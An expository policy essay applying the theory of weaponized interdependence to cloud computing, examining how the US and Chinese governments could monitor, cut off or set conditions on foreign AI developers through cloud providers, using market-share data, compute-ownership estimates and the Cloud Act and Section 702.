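# How governments can use the concentration of cloud computing to coerce foreign AI developers

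## What weaponized interdependence is and how it applies to the cloud

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power over the internet. *Cloud providers*, the largest of which are called *hyperscalers*, own data centers full of networked computers and charge customers to use them. AI developers rely heavily on these providers because building and running an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, and few organizations own that many. A handful of companies supply most of this computing power, or *compute*, and nearly all of them are headquartered in the United States or China. A developer in Paris or São Paulo therefore usually works on machines whose owner must obey a foreign government.

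Political scientists call it *weaponized interdependence* when a state uses its legal power over the busiest points of a global network to watch others or shut them out. Two scholars coined the term in 2019, writing mainly about banks and the internet. How well it applies to AI developers depends a good deal on what they rent from cloud providers.

### What a cloud provider sells

Providers sell compute in several forms, which differ in how much the provider handles. Under *infrastructure as a service*, the customer rents the servers that hold the chips and runs whatever software it likes on them. On a managed platform, the provider looks after the machines and supplies tools for building models, and the customer brings its data and code. Many customers instead buy access to a finished model, sending it questions over the internet and paying by the amount of text it processes.

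If the service stops, the effect on the customer depends on which of these products it bought. A developer that trained its own model on rented servers can copy that model to another company's machines, but a business that only bought answers from a finished model has nothing to copy.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During *training*, machines process an enormous body of text or images, measure how far the model's predictions miss, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat. A big training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on compute providers as intermediaries for regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted that the training methods of the time required those chips to be in one place. Running the finished model, called *inference*, takes little compute per answer, but a popular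 model needs a great deal in total because it serves many users every day. A developer that loses its compute therefore cannot finish the models it is training or serve its existing customers.

AI developers rent computing mainly for financial reasons. A large data center needs land, electricity, cooling and fast connections as well as chips, and its owner pays for all of it before earning anything. Demand for training also comes in bursts, so a developer that bought enough chips for its largest run would leave many of them idle afterwards. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2025) describes the cloud as turning servers from something each organization buys for itself into infrastructure that many share. Among leading AI companies, OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for computing, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

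A developer that rents from a foreign cloud company may still use machines in its own country. Corporate policies and data laws lead many organizations to keep their most important work at home, and providers have built data centers abroad to win that business. For example, a French developer may rent chips in a French data center from an American firm. France is the *host country*, where the machines are located, and the US government is the provider's *home government*. Most of what follows concerns the home government.

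### Farrell and Newman's theory

The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out the theory in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They thought the imbalance of power in international networks would last, and argued against a common view among liberal scholars of globalization that trade and communication spread power around by making countries depend on one another. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, the best-known proponents of that view, accepted that the United States looked like the center of many networks but expected the imbalance to shrink with time.

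Their reasoning starts with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, which may be firms, people or machines, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to attach themselves to nodes that already have many ties, because some services become more useful as more people join them and because well-connected nodes learn more than others do. An early lead therefore widens, and it is hard to reverse because a challenger must offer something better and persuade many users to move together. The result is a network with a few *hubs*, the firms or facilities that most of the traffic or business passes through. Companies build hubs for profit and efficiency, usually without considering statecraft.

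Every hub falls under some state's law, and most hubs arose in the United States and Western Europe, which led in the technologies of the last wave of globalization. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can make the firm that runs it hand over the information it sees. Farrell and Newman call this the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe all the inmates. The state can also make the firm refuse service to someone, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Both effects reach people who have no direct dealings with that state. This distinguishes the theory from older accounts of economic power, in which a country closes its own market or withholds its own exports. Drezner adds in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), which he edited with Farrell and Newman, that a country can escape dependence on one trading partner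 more easily than dependence on a whole network.

To gain either effect, a state needs both jurisdiction and suitable institutions, meaning laws that let officials compel the firm, an agency able to use those laws, and domestic politics that tolerate their use. Farrell and Newman expected a state with strong institutions to gain both effects and a state with patchy ones to gain one or neither. Where several states share control over the hubs, they may have to agree before any of them can act.

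The article's two cases are SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between the world's banks, and the internet. SWIFT gave the United States and the European Union both the panopticon and chokepoint effects. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records by subpoena after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and an EU regulation made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. The internet gave the United States only the panopticon effect. American law let the government compel technology companies to produce records on foreigners, and intelligence agencies tapped traffic crossing American networks.

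The US Treasury had an office that administered sanctions and could use American banks' position in dollar payments to discipline foreign banks. Nobody in Washington had comparable power to make internet companies drop foreign users. Since the 1990s, governments had chosen to let the internet regulate itself and had largely given up the means to direct its companies. The United States even wrote exceptions into its Iran sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication there.

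The contrast is persuasive about surveillance but weaker about exclusion, because Farrell and Newman give a second reason for American restraint. Successive administrations believed that an open internet spread democracy and made money for American companies. The United States at the time lacked both the tools and the wish to cut others off, so it is unclear from this one case which of the two explains its restraint. Farrell and Newman fairly describe their evidence as a plausibility probe. The distinction matters for the cloud because a government can change its mind about openness much faster than it can pass laws.

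### How well the cloud fits

In 2019, Farrell and Newman listed cloud providers among the internet's central hubs. They also repeated an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic went through Amazon's facilities in Northern Virginia, but in the headline of the magazine article they cited, that figure was for all of Loudoun County.

The cloud is concentrated for a different reason than banking. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a rented chip works equally well whoever else rents one. Cloud providers grow large mainly because large data centers cost less to run per chip. A customer can therefore leave without persuading others to follow, provided that suitable chips are available elsewhere. Customers stay because chips are scarce and moving is difficult. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues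 that a chokepoint's power depends not only on market share but also on switching costs, inventories and the time rivals need to build new capacity. Rivals would need a long time to build cloud capacity. Drezner observes that technologies with massive fixed costs are generally less exposed to disruption, and few industries have higher fixed costs than the cloud.

The large cloud providers have data centers in many countries, so it is not obvious which government can exploit their position. Lehdonvirta and colleagues address this using Gjesvik's *Private infrastructure in weaponized interdependence* (2022), a study of transatlantic cables. Consortia of national telephone companies owned the older cables, almost all of which came ashore at a few places in the United States and Britain, and this gave those two governments control through territory. Since about 2010 the hyperscalers have laid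 their own cables, and the landing points have multiplied while ownership has narrowed to a few rich firms. In such a network the hub is the firm, wherever its buildings are, and the state that can exploit it is the firm's home state.

American and Chinese law supports this reading. The US Cloud Act of 2018 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can give American authorities access to data that American companies hold in any country, and scholars think China's National Intelligence Law has a similar effect. Europe is in a weaker position because none of the six hyperscalers that Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied is European. European governments have power over data centers on their own soil but have no home firm with comparable reach.

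The legal institutions that apply to the cloud in 2026 differ from those that applied to the internet in 2019. The legal means of surveillance already existed in 2019. The legal means to cut off access come mostly from *export controls*, rules that require a government license before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons or places. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the US rules. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), those rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, but the bureau could attach cloud restrictions to a chip export license or use its authority over the activities of US persons. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau regulate *remote access*, the use of chips over a network by someone who does not possess them.

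By then the Commerce Department had gone further with finished models. In June 2026 it ordered one American company to obtain a license before serving any foreigner with its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe that order as the closing of a chokepoint. The United States thus has an experienced agency and much improvised authority, but no settled statute for rented compute.

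### Why rented compute is easier to withdraw than exported chips

Governments that want to limit foreign AI development have mostly restricted the sale of chips. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan (2023) compare these restrictions with controls on renting chips through the cloud. An exporting government can decide where a chip goes first, but after that it has no direct control over resale, cannot see what the owner does with the chip and cannot take it back. It can only punish diversions it happens to discover. Heim and Egan mention research on chips with built-in remote controls, which would give governments some control after the sale.

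A rental works differently at each of those points. The provider can check who the customer is throughout the rental, and it knows how much compute the customer uses because it bills for that use. It can also reduce or end the service at any stage, which may mean suspending an account within minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this as a control that governments could use today, since providers already suspend accounts and limit access to chips in their ordinary business.

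This precision takes continuous work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the shift from controlling chips to controlling remote access as a shift from blocking separate shipments to managing the accumulation and use of compute over time, with a heavier compliance burden. A customs officer stops a shipment once, but a control on rentals requires the provider to keep records and enforce the rules for as long as the customer stays.

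Heim and Egan advised the American government against cutting off whole countries. They reasoned that the government lost little by waiting, because it could shut off access later, and that keeping foreign developers on American clouds preserved "a useful chokepoint for strategic oversight and control". On this view, a home government has an interest in letting its cloud companies rent freely to foreign developers it may later want to stop.

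### Firms, exits and mutual dependence

Marieke de Goede and Carola Westermeier, whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues quote, object that the theory treats networks as "passive sites that hegemonic powers can use and misuse". SWIFT's history partly supports them. When an international anti-money-laundering body asked for its records in 1992, SWIFT refused, and it kept governments at a distance for most of the decade. A cloud provider that earns money abroad has strong reasons to do the same. SWIFT gave in, however, when the Treasury served it with enforceable subpoenas. Firms can delay or narrow a demand, or lobby against the law behind it, but they have much less room to resist once they receive a lawful order.

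Drezner observes that countries hesitate to join a network that a rival state plainly runs, such as Russia's gas pipelines, but are more relaxed about one that companies or nonprofits have built. They relax further the longer the state at the center leaves its power unused. A cloud provider's apparent independence therefore helps draw foreign customers into its home government's reach, and each time that government openly uses its power, those customers trust the provider less.

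Governments of countries without hyperscalers also make choices about whose cloud infrastructure they host. Lehdonvirta and colleagues compared the locations of the six hyperscalers' infrastructure in October 2023 with countries' trade and security ties. Countries that imported more from the United States or China hosted more of that power's cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host its providers, even after allowing for trade. Lehdonvirta and colleagues take this as a sign that governments avoid hubs controlled by a hostile power. Their data cover 37 countries at a single moment, so they cannot show what caused the pattern. Still, the pattern fits badly with the idea that the two powers simply push their clouds outward.

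Customers can move to a provider under a more relaxed government or buy their own machines, which an order to a cloud provider would not affect. TikTok announced in 2021 that it would switch from Alibaba's cloud to Amazon's for its business outside China, which suggests that even a very large user can change providers. But TikTok made this decision under political pressure, not during a cutoff.

Farrell and Newman argue that users stay in a network until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Drezner thinks that rivals will struggle to build competing networks from scratch, and he points to the feeble attempts to replace the dollar. His argument applies only partly to the cloud, because Chinese hyperscalers already compete abroad. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can probably find them somewhere, but one that needs tens of thousands may find no provider with enough to spare, or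 only one that answers to the other great power.

The remaining objection is that dependence runs both ways, a point that goes back to Keohane and Nye. The United States hosts leading chip designers and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asian factories to make its chips, memory and electronics. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* calls the result asymmetric interdependence. Farrell and Newman acknowledged in 2019 that targets might retaliate in kind, and by 2025 they thought this was happening. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Weaponized World Economy* treated the June 2025 "framework deal" between Washington and Beijing as the start of an age in which other countries weaponize interdependence against the United States, as it had done to them.

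China can respond to U.S. pressure in one market with pressure in another, which gives it some protection. A developer in a country that supplies nothing the United States badly needs lacks that protection, so its dependence on the cloud is close to the one-sided dependence that the theory of weaponized interdependence describes.

### Watching, cutting off and setting conditions

The government of a cloud provider's home country can use its power over the provider to monitor customers, obtaining records of who rents compute, how much they use and, where the law allows, the data they store. It can also make the provider cut off a single customer, a country or all foreign customers at once.

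A government can also let the service continue only while the customer or the customer's government meets certain conditions. A condition may concern the compute itself, such as a cap on the amount or a ban on weapons research, or it may be an unrelated political concession. Farrell and Newman don't name this use separately, though they do say that states can exploit hubs to compel policy changes. It draws on both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect they describe. The government needs some view of what cloud customers are doing to know whether they are keeping a condition on use, and it needs a believable threat of cutoff to make them keep any condition.

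## Who controls the world's AI compute

A government's power to coerce foreign AI developers depends first on how much of the world's compute its own companies hold. Analysts estimate this from cloud revenue, AI chip sales and customs records. Each method counts something different, but all put American companies first and Chinese companies a distant second.

### Cloud revenue

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates each quarter how much businesses spend on cloud infrastructure and each provider's share. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the firm's figures for July to September 2026. Amazon took 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 percent each, and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, had 3 percent. SAP, the German software firm, was the only European company with at least 1 percent.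 Total spending reached $168 billion, 55 percent more than a year before.

The combined share of the three leaders has hardly changed during this growth. It is now 61 percent, and according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) it was 63 percent a year earlier and 61 percent in 2023. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, attribute this stability to a price war. After Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, many firms copied it, and they competed on price because rented servers are much alike. Between 2014 and 2016 the leaders cut prices repeatedly and took heavy losses. AT&T and several smaller firms gave up, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had the cash to continue. These three invested more than $200 billion in data centers in 2024, a sum that few newcomers could match.

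A cloud company cannot move its data centers to escape a law it dislikes, whereas a company that runs a website or an app can move its legal base. Tan and Thelen argue that the big providers have therefore sought an accommodation with the US government, which helps them build at home and uses export controls against their foreign competitors. If Tan and Thelen are right, American providers will resist their government less than other technology firms have.

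Revenue is a rough guide to AI compute. Synergy counts spending on every kind of cloud service, so hosting a payroll system adds to a provider's share just as training a model does. It does not count computing that companies do for themselves, so Meta, which owns a great many AI chips but has no cloud business, is missing from the list. Some of the revenue also passes through two companies on the list, because Anthropic, which appears with 2 percent, rents nearly all of its hardware from the others.

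### Chip ownership

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead estimates who owns the chips, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. It adds up different chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owns the most, though it is only third in cloud revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, most of them chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

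These figures measure who owns chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so chips that a Chinese company rents abroad do not count toward the Chinese share. The figures also do not show how much computing a provider could rent out, because Google and Meta need many of their chips to rank advertisements and run their own products. Outside investors own part of some data centers that Epoch attributes to a technology company.

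Epoch's figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's research, estimates that smuggled compute through 2025 amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records give these estimates some support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

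Customs records also show roughly where chips end up. Epoch AI used them in October 2026 to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is larger by this estimate than in the ownership figures, and smuggling probably explains part of the difference.

Much of this compute serves Americans, so exports are a better measure of US leverage over foreigners. The American lead is wider in exports. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports.

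### Territory, provider and chip maker

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures control in three ways, by how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the companies that sold the chips. It uses the published offerings of nine cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market.

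According to Deloitte, a study found that only 34 countries host AI compute that the public can rent, and 24 of those have chips suitable for training. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number of host countries at 33. By either count, about 160 countries have none. Most host countries rely on foreign companies for the cloud service or the chips, and American and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of all AI compute.

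Each kind of control gives a government different powers. The host country can refuse a building permit, inspect the site or make the operator obey its data laws. It could also seize the building, though it would then have to run the machines without the provider's software and staff. The provider's home government can watch customers and cut them off. The chip maker's home government has little power over chips already sold, as the previous section explained, but it can stop the data center from buying more. The data center would then gradually fall behind as its machines aged and competitors bought better ones.

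Chips are the most concentrated layer of AI compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Even locally owned data centers in Europe or the Gulf therefore almost always run on American-designed chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading chips.

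A country that builds data centers at home may gain less independence than it expects. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and concluded that local construction does not guarantee sovereignty if foreign companies run the facilities. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same gap between where companies are headquartered and where they operate across the AI industry. Vietnam hosts four of the supply chain positions they track, but Vietnamese firms hold only one. Swiss firms hold nine positions, while one is located in Switzerland.

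Liu and Turobov warn that a company's headquarters or factory in a country does not prove that the country's government is in control. In Farrell and Newman's theory, a state also needs certain laws and agencies to coerce others, and counts of data centers and chips don't include these.

### Where American and Chinese providers build abroad

For their earlier comparison of cloud locations with trade and conflict, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted *availability zones*, each a group of roughly one to three large, connected data centers. Using the companies' websites, they found that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent had 526 zones as of October 2023. Of these, 73 were in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 in 37 other countries and territories. American companies ran 219 of those 316 zones and Chinese companies ran 97.

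The study tested three explanations for where cloud providers build. Providers might build where their compatriots already do business. The two great powers might be pushing their clouds into countries they want to influence. Or the host governments might be choosing whom to let in. The last two are hard to tell apart, because both predict that American allies will host American clouds.

A great power that wants leverage over a hostile country has good reason to get its cloud companies in there, but that country's government would want to keep them out. The Chinese government, for example, sponsored an Alibaba data center in Manila while Chinese and Philippine ships were clashing at sea. If such cases were typical, countries with a history of conflict with China would host more Chinese cloud infrastructure than others.

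Lehdonvirta and colleagues estimated the odds that a given zone in a country belonged to an American company. They based the estimate on the country's balance of imports from the United States and China, its balance of exports to them, its security ties, and any military disputes with either power since 1990. They counted membership of NATO or major American ally status as a tie to the United States, and membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that China helped to found, as a tie to China.

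A cloud zone is less likely to be American in a country that has more conflict with the United States. In a country with average conflict, imports, exports and security ties, the model gives a zone about a 70 percent chance of being American. A shift of one standard deviation toward conflict with the United States multiplies the odds by 0.67, which lowers the chance to about 61 percent. A shift of the same size toward American imports multiplies the odds by 1.46, and one toward security ties with the United States by 1.35. Exports made no clear difference. Taiwan illustrates the effect of conflict, since all of its zones were American even though it buys far more from China than from the United States.

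These results are less certain than the multipliers suggest. The model treats the 316 zones almost as separate decisions, though a provider often builds several together in one country. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues allowed for differences between countries that their four facts did not capture, the effects had the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. They prefer the simpler model because the data did not meet the assumptions of the more complex one, and 37 countries are too few to settle the matter.

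Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that countries have some freedom when two powers offer cloud hubs that they lack when only one does. Governments have always been able to keep a foreign company off their territory. But when one power owned all the hubs, refusing them meant doing without a service the economy needed, so few governments refused. Once a second power offers similar hubs, a government can turn one power away and still have a cloud. Ukraine used that freedom under pressure in 2022, when it moved its critical government registries to American clouds after the Russian invasion.

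The argument holds better for ordinary computing than for AI. In the study, an availability zone full of office servers counts as much as one full of the newest chips, and China has far fewer advanced chips to offer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A company that wants to train a large model may therefore have only one supplier, even where a ministry that wants to store tax records can bargain with two.

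### Counting companies and counting governments

Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. The following results use Synergy's market-share figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| Provider | Share (percent) | Contribution to the index | Home country |
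|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 | United States |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 | United States |
| Google | 16 | 256 | United States |
| Oracle | 4 | 16 | United States |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 | China |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 | United States |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2 each | 12 | United States |
| Akamai, Databricks, IBM, OpenAI, Snowflake | about 1 each | 5 | United States |
| Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, Tencent | about 1 each | 6 | China |
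| SAP | about 1 | 1 | Germany |

The largest cloud companies together hold about 90 percent of the market. Their squared market shares add up to 1,358 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, and the small firms that share the rest would add ten points at most. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this standard the cloud market is only moderately concentrated. A customer unhappy with Amazon has several large competitors to turn to.

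The shares are much more concentrated when added up by home country. Companies headquartered in the United States hold about 79 percent, Chinese companies 10 percent and the German company 1 percent. If each country's companies counted as one, the index would be 79 squared plus 10 squared plus 1, or 6,342, nearly five times as high.

For coercion, a country's share of the market matters more than how that share is divided among companies, because one government order can bind every company in the country. If Amazon alone drops a customer, companies with 74 percent of the market can still serve it. If the US government forbids all American companies to serve that customer, at most 21 percent of the market is left. About half of that is Chinese, and some of the small firms in the rest are probably American too. If a court broke Amazon into 26 companies with 1 percent each, the concentration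 index would fall by 650 points, to about 700, but the US government could still reach 79 percent of the market.

China could do little harm to most foreign customers by cutting them off, since about 90 percent of the market would remain open to them. It has the most leverage in countries where Chinese companies are the only hyperscale providers with local infrastructure, as they were in Malaysia and Thailand in October 2023.

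A customer outside China would have less to fall back on than the 21 percent market share implies, because a provider with 10 percent of the revenue may have no spare chips, and Chinese state telecom companies such as China Mobile earn most of their money at home. Accidents have already given some idea of how much customers depend on single companies. Tan and Thelen mention an Amazon outage in late 2025 that disrupted Lloyds Bank, Bank of Scotland and the British government's website. Customers of other American providers could carry on as usual, but they could not have done so if the American government had ordered the stoppage.

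### How dependence looks for three kinds of developer

In October 2023, all the hyperscale zones in Sweden, Finland and Norway were American. A Stockholm lab renting from a hyperscaler inside Sweden would therefore have been in the same position as the French developer in the previous section, using machines in its own country run by an American company. If the lab moved to a European provider, it would no longer be exposed to American orders to its cloud provider. The new provider would still need American chips to grow, and would probably have fewer of them. Deloitte expects companies outside the United States and China to raise their share of AI compute from 10 to 20 percent by 2030, partly because governments in Europe and elsewhere are funding it.

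A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia is exposed to the power of several governments. Epoch AI notes that such rentals are generally legal under American export controls, as long as the provider checks sanctions lists and the customer follows certain restrictions on use. If the provider is American, the US government can find out what the Chinese company is doing and stop it. If the provider is Alibaba, the US government can act only on the supply of chips, while Beijing has authority over both the provider and the customer. Malaysia can regulate the data center in either case.

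Rented American chips are the part of a Chinese developer's compute that Washington can most easily take away. It can affect chips already smuggled into China only by cutting off repairs and software updates. It cannot take away Huawei's chips once they are built, though Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei loses access to foreign memory chips.

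American labs also rent their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that they owned very little of this hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Each of these companies has also invested in the lab it supplies. OpenAI also rents from Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic has since begun renting from SpaceX, which competes with it in AI models.

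For these labs, the risk of depending on cloud companies is mostly commercial. Their cloud providers could raise prices or favor their own models, but the US government can send an order directly to a lab in San Francisco without going through a cloud company, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026.

The labs' foreign customers are in a weaker position. A hospital in Madrid that uses an American model depends on both the company that made the model and the cloud company that runs it. The large American cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the hospital may have a contract only with the cloud company. The US government could stop the service with an order to either company.

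## What a home government can learn about foreign developers

What a home government can learn from a cloud provider depends partly on what the provider can see and which law the government uses.

### What the provider sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them to find out what data they collect. Providers have each customer's name, billing address, payment details and the IP addresses from which its staff log in. A customer can fake much of this, but it can hardly fake the technical records used for billing, which list the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Providers also monitor the health of their machines, so they know how much power a cluster draws and how much data its computers exchange. Some also record how busy each chip is.

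The bill alone can reveal a large training run. Suppose a developer in Paris rents 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds. At full speed the cluster would perform:

16,384 × (0.99 × 10¹⁵) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips never reach full speed because they spend time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak, the total is about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this run would be at about five times the threshold. The provider can't tell the true percentage from the bill, but any figure between 30 and 50 percent gives a total between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵. The bill would cover 35 million chip-hours, or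 about $71 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour, and few customers spend that much.

The bill does not show whether the customer used its chips to train one large model, run hundreds of small experiments or answer questions from the public, but power and network records help to distinguish these uses. In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic enters or leaves the data center. A cluster that serves the public exchanges data with the internet all day.

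Software can sort jobs in this way automatically. Heim and colleagues cite a test on a public collection of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT cluster, where a program was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten model designs a job used. Other researchers sorted jobs similarly using only power readings. Heim and colleagues doubt that providers would do as well in practice, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

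A developer can also try to hide a run by splitting it among providers. If it rents the 16,384 chips from three providers for 30 days each and moves the partly trained model from one to the next, each provider will record only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers track the rate of computing as well as the total, since each of the three would still see a very large cluster. No single provider could prove the run took place, but a government with jurisdiction over all three could add up the operations they recorded. Few large providers are beyond Washington's reach, so a developer would struggle to find three that are.

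A government could learn from such records roughly when a foreign developer started training its next model, how big the run was and when it finished. It could not learn how good the model was, because developers differ in the quality of their data and methods. To judge that, it would need the model itself or the developer's messages about it.

### What encryption hides

Heim and colleagues found that providers do not normally inspect a customer's code or data, and that they promise by contract not to unless maintaining the service or complying with the law requires it. Encryption can prevent a provider from reading some of the data even under a court order.

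Providers usually encrypt data on their disks and networks. This keeps out thieves, but a provider that holds the keys can still decrypt the data for a government. Customers can instead hold the keys on their own equipment, so that the provider cannot read the files. But *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the provider then cannot restore the data if the customer loses the key.

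Encryption keys held by the customer work well for protecting backups but poorly for protecting training. Training a large model on encrypted data is impractical, so the rented machine must first decrypt the data and the model, leaving both in the memory of a computer that the provider controls.

*Confidential computing* is meant to close this gap. Some recent processors, including the H100, have a protected area called a *trusted execution environment*, which the owner of the machine cannot look into. The chip produces a signed statement of what software is running, which the customer can check before sending the keys. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several features of the technique still needed testing in commercial use. The customer must also trust the chip maker, which is usually American. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server, which a cloud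 provider has, could defeat this protection on current Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment.

None of these methods hides the existence or size of a rental:

| What the provider might hand over | Provider holds the keys | Customer holds the keys | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Visible | Visible | Visible |
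| Power draw and volume of network traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Stored data and saved models | Readable | Hidden | Hidden if the customer also holds the keys |
| Data and model while the chips are working | Reachable | Reachable | Hidden unless someone breaks the protection |

A business that pays to use a finished model has less protection than one that rents chips. The model company's machines must process each question in readable form to answer it, and the company may keep copies for a while to check for abuse. Some model companies agree to keep nothing, which limits what a later court order can obtain.

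### The Cloud Act

American officials have two established legal routes to a provider's data, one for criminal investigations and one for intelligence. In criminal investigations, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or Cloud Act, requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever they keep it. In 2013, prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court ruled in 2016 that existing law did not reach data abroad. Congress passed the Cloud Act in response in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case.

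The approval that police or prosecutors need depends on the data they request. To obtain the contents of a customer's files, they need a judge's warrant. Richard (2025), in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate, explains that they must show reasonable grounds to think the data hold evidence of a crime within American jurisdiction. A subpoena, which prosecutors can issue without a judge's approval, is enough to obtain a customer's name, payment details, dates of use and types of service. They can obtain other usage records with a court order that is easier to get than a warrant. American law thus gives the least protection to the records that would reveal a training run.

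Prosecutors can demand data only when investigating a crime, and a lab in Paris breaks no American law by training an excellent model. But violating export controls is a crime, and so is using a false name to get around them. As the United States writes more rules about who may use American chips, its prosecutors will have grounds to investigate more foreign developers.

The government does not have to tell the customer about a warrant or subpoena. The provider may tell the customer unless a judge forbids it, and judges often do. Microsoft said in a 2016 lawsuit that courts had sent it nearly 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, more than two-thirds of them with no end date.

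Providers can refuse only on narrow grounds. Under the Cloud Act, a provider may ask a judge to cancel a demand for a foreign customer's content if complying would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to make such agreements. If the customer's country has no agreement, the provider must rely on older court doctrine, which lets a judge weigh the foreign government's interests against those of the investigation.

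### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without suspecting them of a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the procedure. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification setting out how the agencies will choose their targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, reviews these procedures but does not approve each target, and it can approve the certification for up to a year. The government then sends the companies orders called directives.

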